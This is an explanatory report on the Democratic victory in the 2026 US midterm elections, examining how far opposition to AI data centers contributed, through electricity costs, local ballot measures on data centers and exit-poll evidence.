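# AI, data centers and the Democratic victory in the 2026 US midterm elections

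## The 2026 results and the dispute over data centers

The United States held midterm elections on November 3, 2026, halfway through Donald Trump's second term as president. Voters chose all 435 members of the House of Representatives, 35 of the 100 senators and 36 of the 50 state governors. Republicans had controlled both chambers of Congress, and Democrats won both. Many Democratic candidates had campaigned against AI data centers, the buildings full of computer servers that companies use to train and run AI models, and blamed them for rising electricity bills.

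Accounts of the election differ on how much the data center issue helped Democrats. The morning after the vote, Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers had contributed to Democratic victories. Two days later, in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, Aronoff (2026) cited a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district as a sign that data centers had played a role. Other accounts attributed the Democratic victory mostly to prices, the war with Iran and Trump.

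### Seats and votes

| | Democrats before | Democrats after | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate (100 seats) | 47 | 56 | November 17 |
| House (435 seats) | 215 | at least 259 | December 2 |
| Governorships (50) | 24 | 30 | November 14 |

The Senate count became final on November 17, when the Associated Press (AP), whose race calls most American media follow, declared Mary Peltola the winner in Alaska. Her victory was the Democrats' ninth gain (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). The others came in North Carolina, Maine, Ohio, Texas, Iowa, Kansas, South Carolina and Mississippi. The 56 seats include two held by senators who sit with the Democrats but do not belong to the party (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). Several of these states had not elected a Democrat to the Senate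 for a generation or more. Texas last did so in 1988 and Kansas in 1932 (Mehlman, 2026, *The 2026 Midterm Elections*, a consultant's slide deck that also supplies the "before" figures for Congress).

Three House races were still open in early December. In Minnesota's 1st district, the Democrat led by 324 votes, with a recount under way and certification due on December 8. Two Louisiana districts will vote again on December 12 because no candidate won a majority. Skinner (2026), in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, put the Democratic total at at least 259, so the final number will be between 259 and 262. Even 259 would exceed the 258 seats the party won in 1992 and the 257 it won in 2008, which ABC News (2026) cited for comparison in *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*.

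In the national House vote, a rough measure of the national mood, the Democratic lead grew from 13.4 points on November 11 to 14.2 points on December 2 as western states counted their ballots. *Democrats’ National Lead Keeps Growing* (Political Wire, 2026) reported the later figure, citing the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan election analyst. No party had won a midterm by so much since 1974, the election that followed Richard Nixon's resignation. *Why 2026 was the biggest midterm backlash ever* (Donner, 2026) counted 20 House elections since 1858 with double-digit margins, some of them wider than this one. It based the claim in its title on a combination of measures, including control of a dozen state legislatures changing hands.

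Governorships matter more than usual in the dispute over data centers because states decide most of what affects a data center, including electricity rates and many tax breaks. Democrats won the office from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Iowa and Nevada on or just after election night, and in Alaska ten days later. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat the three-term incumbent Greg Abbott by about 53 percent to 46. Keisha Lance Bottoms won Georgia with 54 percent, and Amy Acton won Ohio with 52 percent against the businessman Vivek Ramaswamy. Gooding (2026) estimated in *Map shows Democratic governors' dramatic surge amid GOP wipeout* that about three-quarters of Americans would live under a Democratic governor if the remaining leads held, which they did. The party last held 30 governorships in 1993, according to Bickerton (2026) in *Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins Makes History With Alaska Victory*.

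### Explanations that need no data centers

A president's party nearly always loses House seats at a midterm. Mehlman's figures show a loss in every midterm since 1946 except those of 1998 and 2002, and the heavier losses have tended to come under unpopular presidents. In 2026 only 37 percent of voters in the exit poll approved of Trump's performance. Harry Truman's party lost 55 seats in 1946, when his approval stood at 33 percent, and George W. Bush's lost 30 in 2006 at 38 percent. Joe Biden's lost just 9 in 2022 at 40 percent. A loss of 44 seats at 37 percent sits well inside that spread. (The comparison is loose, since the earlier approval figures come from Gallup's polls and not from exit polls.)

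*Trump wasn't on the ballot, but Trumpism was* (Morris 2026) tried to separate the two causes and estimated that Trump's unpopularity added about 5 points to the usual midterm swing. Subtracting such estimates from the 14-point margin is not a sound way to estimate the effect of data centers. A voter who blamed Trump for a higher electricity bill would be counted as disapproving of Trump, so the 5 points may already include some of any data-center effect. Someone who disliked Trump for other reasons may also have taken up a complaint about data centers because Democrats were making it.

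Nearly every account of the result cites rising prices. In the AP Voter Poll, a survey of roughly 100,000 midterm voters, about two-thirds said that Trump's policies had fueled inflation. King (2026), in *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate*, reported that voters pointed mainly to his tariffs and to gasoline prices, which had risen with the war in Iran. The war therefore mattered both in itself and through its effect on fuel prices. On election night, Associated Press' *Democrats have won the U.S Senate, ending Republican dominance in Washington* (2026) named the same causes and added concern about corruption in government. The conservative *Washington Examiner* gave a similar account. Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, described a rejection of Trump's agenda, which the war and rising costs had undermined.

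Electricity is one of those prices, which makes the data-center issue hard to isolate. A Democrat could win votes on electricity bills even where there were no data centers nearby. In her last debate in Alaska, Peltola talked about village homes paying "$1,500 a month just for their electricity". Remote Alaskan villages have mostly relied on expensive diesel power for decades.

Forecasters underestimated the size of the win. Two weeks before the vote, the Cook Political Report expected Democrats to gain 10 to 20 House seats, according to News From The States' *With 2 weeks until midterms, analysts say Dems still on track* (2026), and they gained at least 44. The forecasters may have left out a factor, and data centers are an obvious candidate, but they could equally have given too little weight to gasoline prices or to Trump's standing. National Journal's *A midterm result on steroids* (2026)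 supports the second explanation, arguing that all the usual factors were at work and that each was unusually strong.

The state results leave some room for causes that differed from state to state. Mehlman compared each state's 2026 Senate margin with its 2024 presidential margin and found a shift toward Democrats of almost 26 points in Texas, 20 in Georgia, 16 in Ohio and about 6 in Minnesota. Texas and Georgia have many data centers, but Kansas, which has far fewer, shifted 21 points. Candidates also explain part of these differences, so the state-level pattern is weak evidence about the effect of data centers.

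Data centers could have added to the Democratic victory without deciding it. Democrats won 259 House seats, so they could have lost 41 of them and still had the 218 needed for a majority. In the Senate they need 51 seats, since Vice President JD Vance breaks ties for the Republicans. It seems very unlikely that data centers tipped at least six of the seats Democrats won, which is how many it would have taken to decide control. They could more plausibly have decided a single close race. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) showed the two candidates for Mississippi's Senate seat only dozens of votes apart in its live count on the morning of November 4, and almost anything could have made the difference in a race that tight.

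### How a data center can raise household bills

An AI data center looks like a very large warehouse and holds rows of servers with specialized chips that run day and night, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. Engineers measure its size by the rate at which it draws electricity, in megawatts (MW). Companies now plan campuses of 1,000 MW or more. A campus running constantly at 1,000 MW would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about as much as 800,000 average American homes.

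A household's electricity bill covers the cost of power stations, long-distance high-voltage lines, and local wires. A new data center can raise each of these costs in a somewhat different way.

Data centers can raise electricity prices first by adding demand. When a large new customer joins a grid, the operator has to call on more power stations, including older and costlier ones that would otherwise stand idle. In regions with a wholesale market, the most expensive station in use sets the price for all of them, so everyone's power costs more. New power stations take longer to build than data centers, which can go up in about two years, so the price stays high until supply catches up.

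The utility may also need to expand the grid with a new substation, heavier lines or another transmission route. It pays for these up front and recovers the money from customers over decades, plus a profit that the regulator allows.

The last step is deciding who pays, which is as much a political question as a technical one. In most states, a public utility commission decides which costs the utility may recover and how to divide them among households, shops and industry. Its members are appointed by the governor or legislature, or elected by voters. A data center usually pays for its own connection. The cost of strengthening the wider network is harder to attribute to one customer, and commissions often divide it among all customer groups according to their share of peak demand. If the utility builds for a data center that closes early or never opens, the remaining customers may have to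 cover what the data center would have paid.

The best-known numerical example comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including New Jersey, Virginia, Ohio and Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available at times of peak demand, a service called capacity. The auction price in most of the region rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year.

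For a household that draws 3 kilowatts, or 0.003 MW, on the hottest afternoon of the summer, capacity cost about 9 cents a day ($2.60 a month) at the old price and 81 cents a day (nearly $25 a month) at the new one. If the local utility passes on the full increase, the household's bill rises by about $22 a month even if it uses no more power. New Jersey's regulators announced bill increases of 17 to 20 percent from June 2025, mostly because of the higher capacity price.

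Data centers caused only part of that increase. Old power stations had also closed, and PJM had changed its rules on how much capacity each type of plant could sell. The region's independent market monitor, a firm that checks the auctions for abuse, calculated that existing and forecast data centers accounted for $9.3 billion of the auction's $14.7 billion cost. For the household above, that share is roughly $16 of the $25.

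Elsewhere, data centers can have little effect on bills or even lower them. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, so a big new customer that pays its full share leaves less for the others to pay. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found in 2025 that states where demand had grown fastest since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases than the rest. Their data ended in 2024, just before the PJM price jump, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. New demand is cheap to serve while there is spare capacity and expensive once that capacity is used up. Aging equipment, storm and wildfire damage and the price of natural gas have also raised bills in many places that have few data centers.

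Regulators can shield households from some of the costs of supplying data centers. In 2025 Ohio's utilities commission required new data centers in the territory of AEP Ohio, one of the state's big utilities, to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. The rule addresses the risk that a utility builds for a data center that never opens. It does little about the price of power, which is set in a regional market that no single state controls.

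Neighbors also have complaints unrelated to bills. Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water, and the largest can use millions of gallons a day at the height of summer. Cooling fans hum around the clock, and operators regularly test backup diesel generators. Campuses can take up hundreds of acres, often farmland. Once built, they employ few people for their size, and states give up substantial revenue to attract them. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centers cost $928 million in fiscal year 2023, according to the state legislature's auditors. But counties that host data centers can collect large sums in property tax, as Loudoun County in northern Virginia does.

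### From the 2025 elections to the 2026 campaign

Data centers were a matter of local dispute in a few places and became a national issue with the elections of November 2025, when three states with rising electricity bills all voted for Democrats.

Virginia has the largest cluster of data centers in the world. Abigail Spanberger, who won the governorship by about 15 points, argued that data center operators should pay their fair share of energy costs. John McAuliff, another Democrat, made data centers the main issue of his campaign for the state legislature in a district at the edge of the cluster, and unseated a Republican. In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill promised to declare a state of emergency over utility costs and freeze rates. She won the governorship by about 14 points, a wider margin than polls had suggested.

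The closest thing to a vote on electricity alone was in Georgia, where two seats on the Public Service Commission, which sets Georgia Power's rates, were up for election. Democrats Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard defeated Republican incumbents with more than 60 percent of the vote. They were the first Democrats to win a statewide election for state office in Georgia since 2006. Both had criticized a series of rate increases and warned that data centers would bring more.

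These results, like those of 2026, don't prove that the issue worked, though campaign strategists could read them that way. Trump was already unpopular, and Democrats did well almost everywhere that autumn, including in races where nobody mentioned electricity. In Georgia, a large part of the rate increases paid for two nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle that had run billions of dollars over budget. Voters there had good reason to be angry about their bills, but at that point data centers mainly gave them reason to fear further increases.

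The issue spread quickly among both Democrats and Republicans. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, called for a national moratorium on building AI data centers. That same month Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, proposed giving local governments the power to reject them.

Data centers also became tied to a second argument, over who should regulate AI. States had begun to pass their own AI laws, and much of the industry wanted Congress to override them with a single national standard. Congress can do this through preemption, which makes federal law prevail over state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have kept states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. In December Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge such laws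 in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the industry still needed Congress to act and prepared to spend heavily on the midterms.

Much of that money went through super PACs. These political committees may raise unlimited sums from individuals and companies and spend them on elections, as long as they do not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. The largest in this field, Leading the Future, favors light regulation under one national standard. A rival network, Public First, is backed by the AI company Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. The two disagree about rules for AI models, and a voter worried about an electricity bill or a substation could care a great deal about data centers without having a view on those rules.

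Trump supported data center construction from the start of his second term. On his second day in office, in January 2025, he stood with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. That July he ordered federal agencies to speed up data center permits. After Republican losses in November 2025, he adjusted his message, writing in January 2026 that he never wanted Americans to pay higher electricity bills because of data centers and that technology companies must "pay their own way". He still publicly defended data centers in August 2026, during the midterm campaign, so Republican candidates who faced local opposition to a project had a president who openly favored building. In October, weeks before the vote, protesters in costume stood outside CoreWeave's AI data center in Kenilworth, New Jersey, with signs that read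 "No data centers".

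## Local votes on data centers

On November 3, voters in parts of ten states also decided town, township and county ballot measures about data centers. These votes are the most direct evidence of what people want done about data centers, since a vote for a Democratic candidate could express almost any grievance. Supporters of restrictions won everywhere except in one small town in North Dakota.

### Counting the measures

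Published counts differ slightly on how often the side favoring restrictions won. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted 40 wins in 41 measures, as Bonatesta reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). Alex Lundry, a pollster who ran a live results tracker on election night, counted 46 wins in 47 measures in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026).

Both numbers include measures that voters defeated as well as restrictions that they passed. Ballotpedia's 40 consists of 27 approved measures and 13 defeated ones. The approved measures include five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. The defeated measures would have helped data centers or expressed support for them. In Boulder City, Nevada, for example, voters refused to add data centers to the permitted uses of a tract of land. Lundry's tracker also counts a "no" to a question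 about allowing data centers as a vote to restrict them.

The tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes a measure if the question itself is about data centers. Such measures include bans, limits on power use, zoning of a particular site, agreements with a developer and advisory questions. The tracker also includes rules requiring a public vote on large developments if their sponsors wrote them to stop a data center. Lundry started from Ballotpedia's list and added to it from county election offices and local reporting, so the larger count is not an independent check on the smaller one.

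Both counts have 21 measures in Ohio. Lundry's list has four more moratoriums (all in Maine), one more ban and one more advisory question, which accounts for the gap of six, though a measure or two may be classified differently in the two lists. Maine's local questions are easy to miss because the state does not report their results, so the tracker's figures had to come from each town. Some news reports gave lower totals, such as 33 wins or 45 measures, because they used the tracker while towns were still counting.

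Ballotpedia also recorded six local votes on data centers earlier in 2026, and the side favoring restrictions won all six. Three more votes were scheduled for December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

### How large the margins were

Lundry counted roughly 260,000 votes across the 47 measures, 73 percent of them for restriction. In the median contest, the restricting side won 77 percent of the vote. The median weights each contest equally, regardless of turnout. These are unofficial results as of November 8, when some places were still counting.

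| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory question | 10 | 81% |
| Decision on a specific project or site | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Process rule that never mentions data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in the village of Perry, Ohio, passed with 87 percent of the vote. It requires the developer of a very large data center to post a bond before receiving certain tax breaks, so the village has some security if the promised tax revenue never arrives.

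Process rules govern how a local government makes decisions but don't decide whether data centers are allowed. In Grove City, Ohio, 55 percent of voters backed a rule requiring a public vote on any development that exceeds set limits on land, electricity or water. Sprigg Township, Ohio, adopted zoning with 53 percent, the narrowest result of the night. Zoning was the only way for the township to get a say over a data center planned at an old power plant, but it also restricts what everyone else may do with their land. Voters who disliked both the data center and zoning had to choose between them, so the 51 percent average probably understates opposition to data centers in these places.

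Wording also appears to have mattered. The side favoring restrictions averaged 76 percent of the vote in the 38 measures whose ballot text contained the words "data center", compared with 64 percent in the nine that did not.

The averages by type suggest that the 12-point gap comes from the process rules, which make up five of those nine measures and averaged 51 percent. Harwood alone accounts for about 5 of the 12 points. For all nine to average 64 percent, the other four must have averaged about 80, which is higher than the average for measures that named data centers. Wilmington's four rezonings would fit, since about 80 percent of voters rejected each one. Leaving out the words "data center" therefore seems to have made little difference where residents already knew which project or site the question concerned.

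### Wilmington, Alhambra and Harwood

In February 2026, the council of Wilmington, a small city in southwestern Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers. Residents gathered enough signatures to force a referendum on overturning the decision, with a separate question for each of the four parcels. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but voters still overturned all four rezonings. Since that project was apparently over, they were mostly deciding whether the land should stay open to another one.

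The result cancels those rezonings but does not ban data centers from the city. Residents had also proposed a measure to restrict data centers more generally, but the Ohio Supreme Court kept it off the ballot in September, as Shakur reported in *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure* (2026). Supporters said they would try again. Four of the restricting side's wins came from a single dispute over one council decision in Wilmington, so the totals overstate the number of separate disputes.

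The city council of Alhambra, California, which has about 80,000 residents and is on the edge of Los Angeles, had already banned data centers when it voted 5 to 0 in July to put the ban before voters. According to Bot Mutiny's *Data Center Bans Go to Voters in 3 Towns Before Nov 3* (2026), a blog post based on city and court documents, the ballot question proposed "affirming the Council adopted ban" and prohibiting data centers in every zone of the city. It exempted data facilities that only support another business on the same site, so a hospital could keep its own server room.

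Alhambra's measure to ban data centers had 83 percent support on November 8, with ballots still to count. It makes the ban harder to lift, because repealing a voter-approved ordinance in California generally takes another public vote. Neighboring Monterey Park passed a similar ban in June, which Betz (2026) described in *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The Alhambra vote shows that opposition extends well beyond farm towns. Still, the council was unanimous and the ban was already in force, so residents gave up little by voting yes.

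Harwood, the exception, is about ten miles from Fargo and has fewer than a thousand residents. The dispute there began with a data center that Applied Digital, a Texas company, is building for the software company Oracle. The mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement with the developer in July 2025. Residents learned of the project in August, about three weeks before construction began, according to *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026). In September the council rezoned 320 acres for the data center.

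A residents' group, Voices of Harwood, responded by drafting an amendment to the city's charter. The amendment would have required an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and written findings backed by substantial evidence for any large industrial project. Greenwood noted in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026) that it would not have affected the data center already under construction. Voters rejected the amendment by 325 to 105.

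The headline on that article is therefore misleading. Harwood's voters rejected a review procedure, and people on both sides have said that the question was not simply for or against data centers. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the amendment, said that it could have affected other businesses and would have burdened a small city financially. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for it, had told a local television station that his group was "not objecting to growth". The radio station KFGO republished that report as *Proposed Harwood charter amendment looking to make industrial negotiations more transparent* (2026).

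The campaign was also unusual in having organized, funded opponents. The regional chamber of commerce and some residents paid for mailers urging a "no" vote. Swartz also complained that a rewritten ballot summary made the proposal sound more burdensome than it was, and said he would probably have voted against it himself if he had seen only the summary, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). One such defeat is not enough to tell how much the mailers, the summary and the amendment itself each contributed.

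### Legal force and challenges

Nine of the 41 measures on Ballotpedia's list are advisory, so local officials can legally ignore them. Advisory measures have the highest average in Lundry's figures, 81 percent, but binding measures did nearly as well, which suggests that most voters answered the advisory questions sincerely.

Moratoriums are binding but temporary. The three in Maine on Ballotpedia's list last six months and will lapse in the spring of 2027 unless the towns extend them. Most of the partial bans set a limit of 25 megawatts, which would keep out a 1,000-megawatt campus but allow a small data center. Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, required another public vote on a project at a former General Motors site if it would cost more than $450 million, rather than rejecting it outright.

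Some developers have accepted the results. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, nearly 77 percent of voters approved a charter ban after Smartland Energy proposed a gas plant to power a future data center. Smartland said afterward that it respected the outcome and would take time to reflect, according to *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026), an *Ohio Capital Journal* report carried by The VW Independent.

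The clearest legal challenge is in Trenton, Ohio, where about 80 percent of voters approved a charter amendment banning data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Prologis, a real estate company, was already building one there that was planned to use 250 megawatts. It sued the city in federal court on November 12, as Giella reported in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (2026).

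Prologis relies on the doctrine of vested rights, which may allow a developer to finish a project after the law changes if it has obtained valid permits and spent heavily because of them. Trenton amended its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers, and Prologis argues that its project is permitted and "substantially constructed". Construction was continuing on November 16 (Knobel, 2026, *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*).

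The argument is weaker for projects that have not started. Trenton's amendment also blocked a plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon data center, as Nissley reported in *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026). If Prologis won only because its own project was protected, the limit could still apply to later projects. But the company also calls the amendment unconstitutional, and a ruling on that basis could protect later projects too.

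It isn't obvious who will defend the amendment. Trenton's council held the vote only because the Ohio Supreme Court ordered it to. On November 19 a group of residents asked to join the case, arguing that the city and Prologis "actually share a common goal" even though they are formally opponents (Nissley 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge*).

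Before the vote in Emporia, Kansas, a court ordered the city to put a data center ban on the ballot but suspended the ban's legal effect whatever the result. Voters approved all three Kansas measures that Ballotpedia counted, so the Emporia ban passed without taking effect. Developers have also filed federal lawsuits against city and county moratoriums, claiming that they violate the constitutional right to due process, as Law360 reported in *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*.

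### From local votes to the national result

Some commentators used the local votes to explain the Democratic victory. In *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, Mansoor (2026) called hatred of data centers the main lesson of the election. Four survey researchers suggested in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that the Democratic sweep and the rejection of data centers were related. The local results support that argument less than their margins might suggest.

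One problem is self-selection, since a town seldom votes on data centers unless a company wants to build one there or residents fear that a company will. In Upper Sandusky, the organizer Angela Huffman said people already knew and worried about the issue, so the main difficulty was reaching enough of them to sign the petition in time. Towns where nobody had proposed a data center, or where residents were content with one, are mostly missing from the counts.

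This selection better explains why the votes took place than why the margins were so wide. A determined minority can get a question onto the ballot, but it can't supply 77 percent of the vote. About three-quarters of voters in national exit polls also opposed a data center in their own community, so opinion in the towns that voted may not be unusual. Those towns probably differ more from others in how much residents care about the issue, which matters most in a vote for Congress.

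The local measures also involved few voters. More than 100 million Americans voted in each of the previous two midterms. At that turnout, the 260,000 votes cast on the measures represent at most about one voter in 400, and fewer because each Wilmington voter could answer four questions. Even if every measure had moved a large share of local voters to the Democrats, the direct effect on the national margin would have been too small to notice. Any larger effect would have to come from voters elsewhere who shared the same concerns.

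Opposition to data centers appears to have crossed party lines. Clinton County, which includes Wilmington, gave Trump about three-quarters of its vote in 2024, while Los Angeles County, which includes Alhambra, gave Kamala Harris nearly two-thirds. The side favoring restrictions won about 80 percent in Wilmington and 83 percent in Alhambra. Unless Wilmington's electorate was very different from the rest of the county's, most of the city's Trump voters must have opposed the rezonings. Inland News Today's *Data centers were on the ballot across the nation. They got crushed* (2026) quotes the political scientist David Karol on "bipartisan hostility" toward data centers.

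A Republican in Wilmington could vote against the rezonings and for every Republican candidate on the same ballot. The measure may even have made it easier to stay loyal to the party, since it let voters stop a local project without replacing their representatives. It may also have had the opposite effect, if petition drives and yard signs made data centers a bigger issue in the other races. The vote totals for the measures are consistent with either effect.

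Piqua, Ohio, provides stronger evidence that politicians can lose their jobs over data centers. Voters there banned data centers by two to one and recalled the mayor and two other city commissioners who had approved one for Meta. But a recall is a vote on one official's conduct, so voters could remove a commissioner without changing their view of either national party.

A better test would compare votes in other races between towns with data center measures and similar towns without them. In Ohio, for example, researchers could check whether Upper Sandusky moved further toward Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the state's Senate seat, than other small Republican towns where no company had proposed a data center.

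## What voters said in exit polls and surveys

Only a small part of the electorate could vote on the local measures, so most of the evidence on voters' views comes from surveys. About three-quarters of voters said they did not want a data center in their own community. Pollsters asked separately whether the issue affected people's votes. The published figures range from 1 percent to 57 percent, largely because pollsters worded that question in very different ways.

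### How opposition grew during 2026

Politico's polling shows the trend most clearly because it asked the same question through the year, whether people would support or oppose a data center within three miles of their home. In January, 37 percent said they would support it and 28 percent said they would oppose it. In the second poll, support had fallen to 24 percent and opposition had risen to 41 percent, according to *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers*, a post on an election blog. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported that second poll in mid-July and noted that attitudes had also become more partisan. Less than two weeks before the vote, Politico's *Poll* (2026) reported that half of Americans were opposed.

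Other pollsters found majorities against data centers much earlier. In February, a month after Politico's first poll, 52 percent of respondents told Blue Rose Research, a progressive firm, that they would not support data centers near where people live. Another 8 percent objected only to one in their own community. The firm's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) put support at 16 percent. The environmental group Climate Power commissioned the work, but the wording probably explains more of the difference from Politico's results than the sponsor does. People with no strong view can truthfully say they "would not support" a data center, and 35 percent of respondents in Politico's January poll neither supported nor opposed one.

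Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their community, a figure that Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cited after the election. In June, Reuters (2026) reported that most of the 4,531 people in its poll with Ipsos would oppose a data center in their community, and that only 33 percent agreed that building them so quickly was mainly a good thing. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst wrote in Talking Points Memo that 65 percent of the 1,000 adults they surveyed in August were opposed. In an October CNBC poll, 63 percent did not want an AI data center nearby and 13 percent would support one, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

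The figures from Gallup, Massachusetts and CNBC are, in chronological order, 70, 65 and 63 percent, but they come from different questions put to different samples, so they don't establish a trend. Only the figures in Politico's series are comparable with each other, and they show opposition rising by 22 points in nine months. Comparing Politico's 28 percent in January with the exit poll's 76 percent in November would greatly exaggerate the change.

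Opposition to data centers also grows as they get closer to home. In Stockton University survey results compared by Lundry, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. Many people apparently accept that the country needs some data centers but don't want them nearby.

A general dislike of construction can't account for the opposition to data centers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, asked about several kinds of building, and data centers were the only type with more opponents than supporters, at 46 percent to 26. Respondents favored new housing by 58 percent to 15, roads by 48 to 18, solar farms by 47 to 22 and wind farms by 43 to 22.

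### One exit poll under several names

On election night, CBS and NBC put opposition to a local data center at 76 percent, and the AP put it at about three-quarters. All three figures come from the same survey, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

In 2026 the main television networks and the AP shared the Voter Poll, run by the research company SSRS. It combines the networks' traditional exit poll, in which interviewers approach people who have just voted, with the AP's former survey of registered voters. According to SSRS (2026), this was the first general election in a decade in which the networks and the AP worked together in this way. The methods statement for the 2025 poll explains that the news organizations write the questionnaire together (SSRS, 2025). Each then publishes its own selection and summary of the answers.

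PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) put the sample at about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, and other reports put it closer to 100,000. The survey firm Verasight (2026) contributed 52,414 of the interviews. With a sample this large, chance error in the national figures is tiny, but errors from other causes do not shrink with sample size. If people who agree to take surveys differ from other voters, or if a question's wording favors one answer, the same error appears in the CBS, NBC and AP reports.

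Opposition crossed party lines in this survey, as it had in August.

| Opposed to a data center in their community | Massachusetts survey, August | Voter Poll, November (CBS) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 76% | 87% |
| Independents | 67% | 78% |
| Republicans | 52% | 62% |
| All | 65% | 76% |

Every group was 10 or 11 points higher in November, so the gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed. Some of the difference may be a real increase during the campaign, and some probably reflects the difference between voters and adults in general. CBS also found majorities opposed in cities, suburbs and rural areas.

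CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) concluded that this opposition helped Democratic candidates, since most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats. That does not follow, because most opponents could have voted for Democrats even if data centers changed nobody's vote. In an electorate of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, 87 of the Democrats and 62 of the Republicans would oppose a local data center at CBS's rates. Democrats, who would have voted for their party anyway, would make up 58 percent of the opponents (87 out of 149).

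The same problem affects a result from Ohio, where Sherrod Brown had made data centers a major theme of his Senate campaign. CBS News (2026) reported that voters who opposed a data center in their community backed him. Brown won, and these opponents made up most of the electorate, so he would probably have carried them even if the issue had not affected their votes.

Republicans who opposed data centers are more informative because they had a reason to leave their party. CBS found that 62 percent of Republicans did not want a data center in their area, but Republicans still voted predominantly for Republican candidates, so most of these opponents stayed with the party. The issue evidently mattered less to them than party loyalty or their other reasons for voting Republican. A minority may have switched, and even a small one would be enough to affect a close race.

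Party loyalty may also have shaped opinions about data centers. When pollsters asked whether people supported building more data centers in the United States, half said yes, including 61 percent of Trump's 2024 voters and 49 percent of Harris's. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reported that support was lower when the question described the plan as part of a push by Trump to develop AI. Some Democrats may therefore have turned against data centers because Trump promoted them, in which case their dislike of Trump explains both their opinion and their vote.

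### Why estimates of the issue's weight differ

Political scientists use "salience" to mean how much an issue affects a voter's choice. People can hold firm opinions on an issue of low salience, as many do about daylight saving time. Lundry collected several estimates of how salient data centers were. Three more appear in Christian Britschgi's *It Was a Data Center Election After All* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason; Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026); and NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026).

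| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | Question | Result for data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter Poll, as NBC reported it | Networks and AP | About 80,000 voters | How big a factor was each issue? | 56% crucial or major |
| Voter Poll, as the AP reported it | Networks and AP | The same voters | The same question | About 25% crucial |
| NBC News, October | NBC News | Voters before the election | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |
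| TrueDot, October 29 | OpenAI | 1,952 registered voters | Most important issue in your vote | 3%, 14th of 15 issues |
| Cygnal, after the election | Republican polling firm | Voters | What drove your vote? | 1%, last (for "AI") |
| Hart Research, after the election | Climate Power | Voters in battleground districts | Which party has the advantage on the issue? | Democrats by 21 points |

The first two rows are based on the same answers. NBC's 56 percent combines the 23 percent who called data centers a crucial factor with the 33 percent who called them a major one. The AP reported only the first group, rounding it to "one in four."

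In NBC's report, 56 percent of voters rated data centers as a crucial or major issue, compared with 90 percent for government corruption, 89 percent for the cost of living, 74 percent for the war in Iran and 73 percent for immigration enforcement. Voters could give every issue a high rating. The five percentages add up to 382, so the average voter rated almost four of these five issues as crucial or major.

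Questions that allow only one answer have the opposite weakness. A voter who cares about five issues must leave out four of them, so an issue that ranks second or third for millions of people can score close to zero. *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), a July survey of 1,100 likely voters by Emerson College Polling, found that 28 percent chose threats to democracy as the top issue, 27 percent the economy, 16 percent immigration and 13 percent health care, which left 16 percent for all other issues combined. The same poll reported growing opposition to data centers, even though few voters put that issue first.

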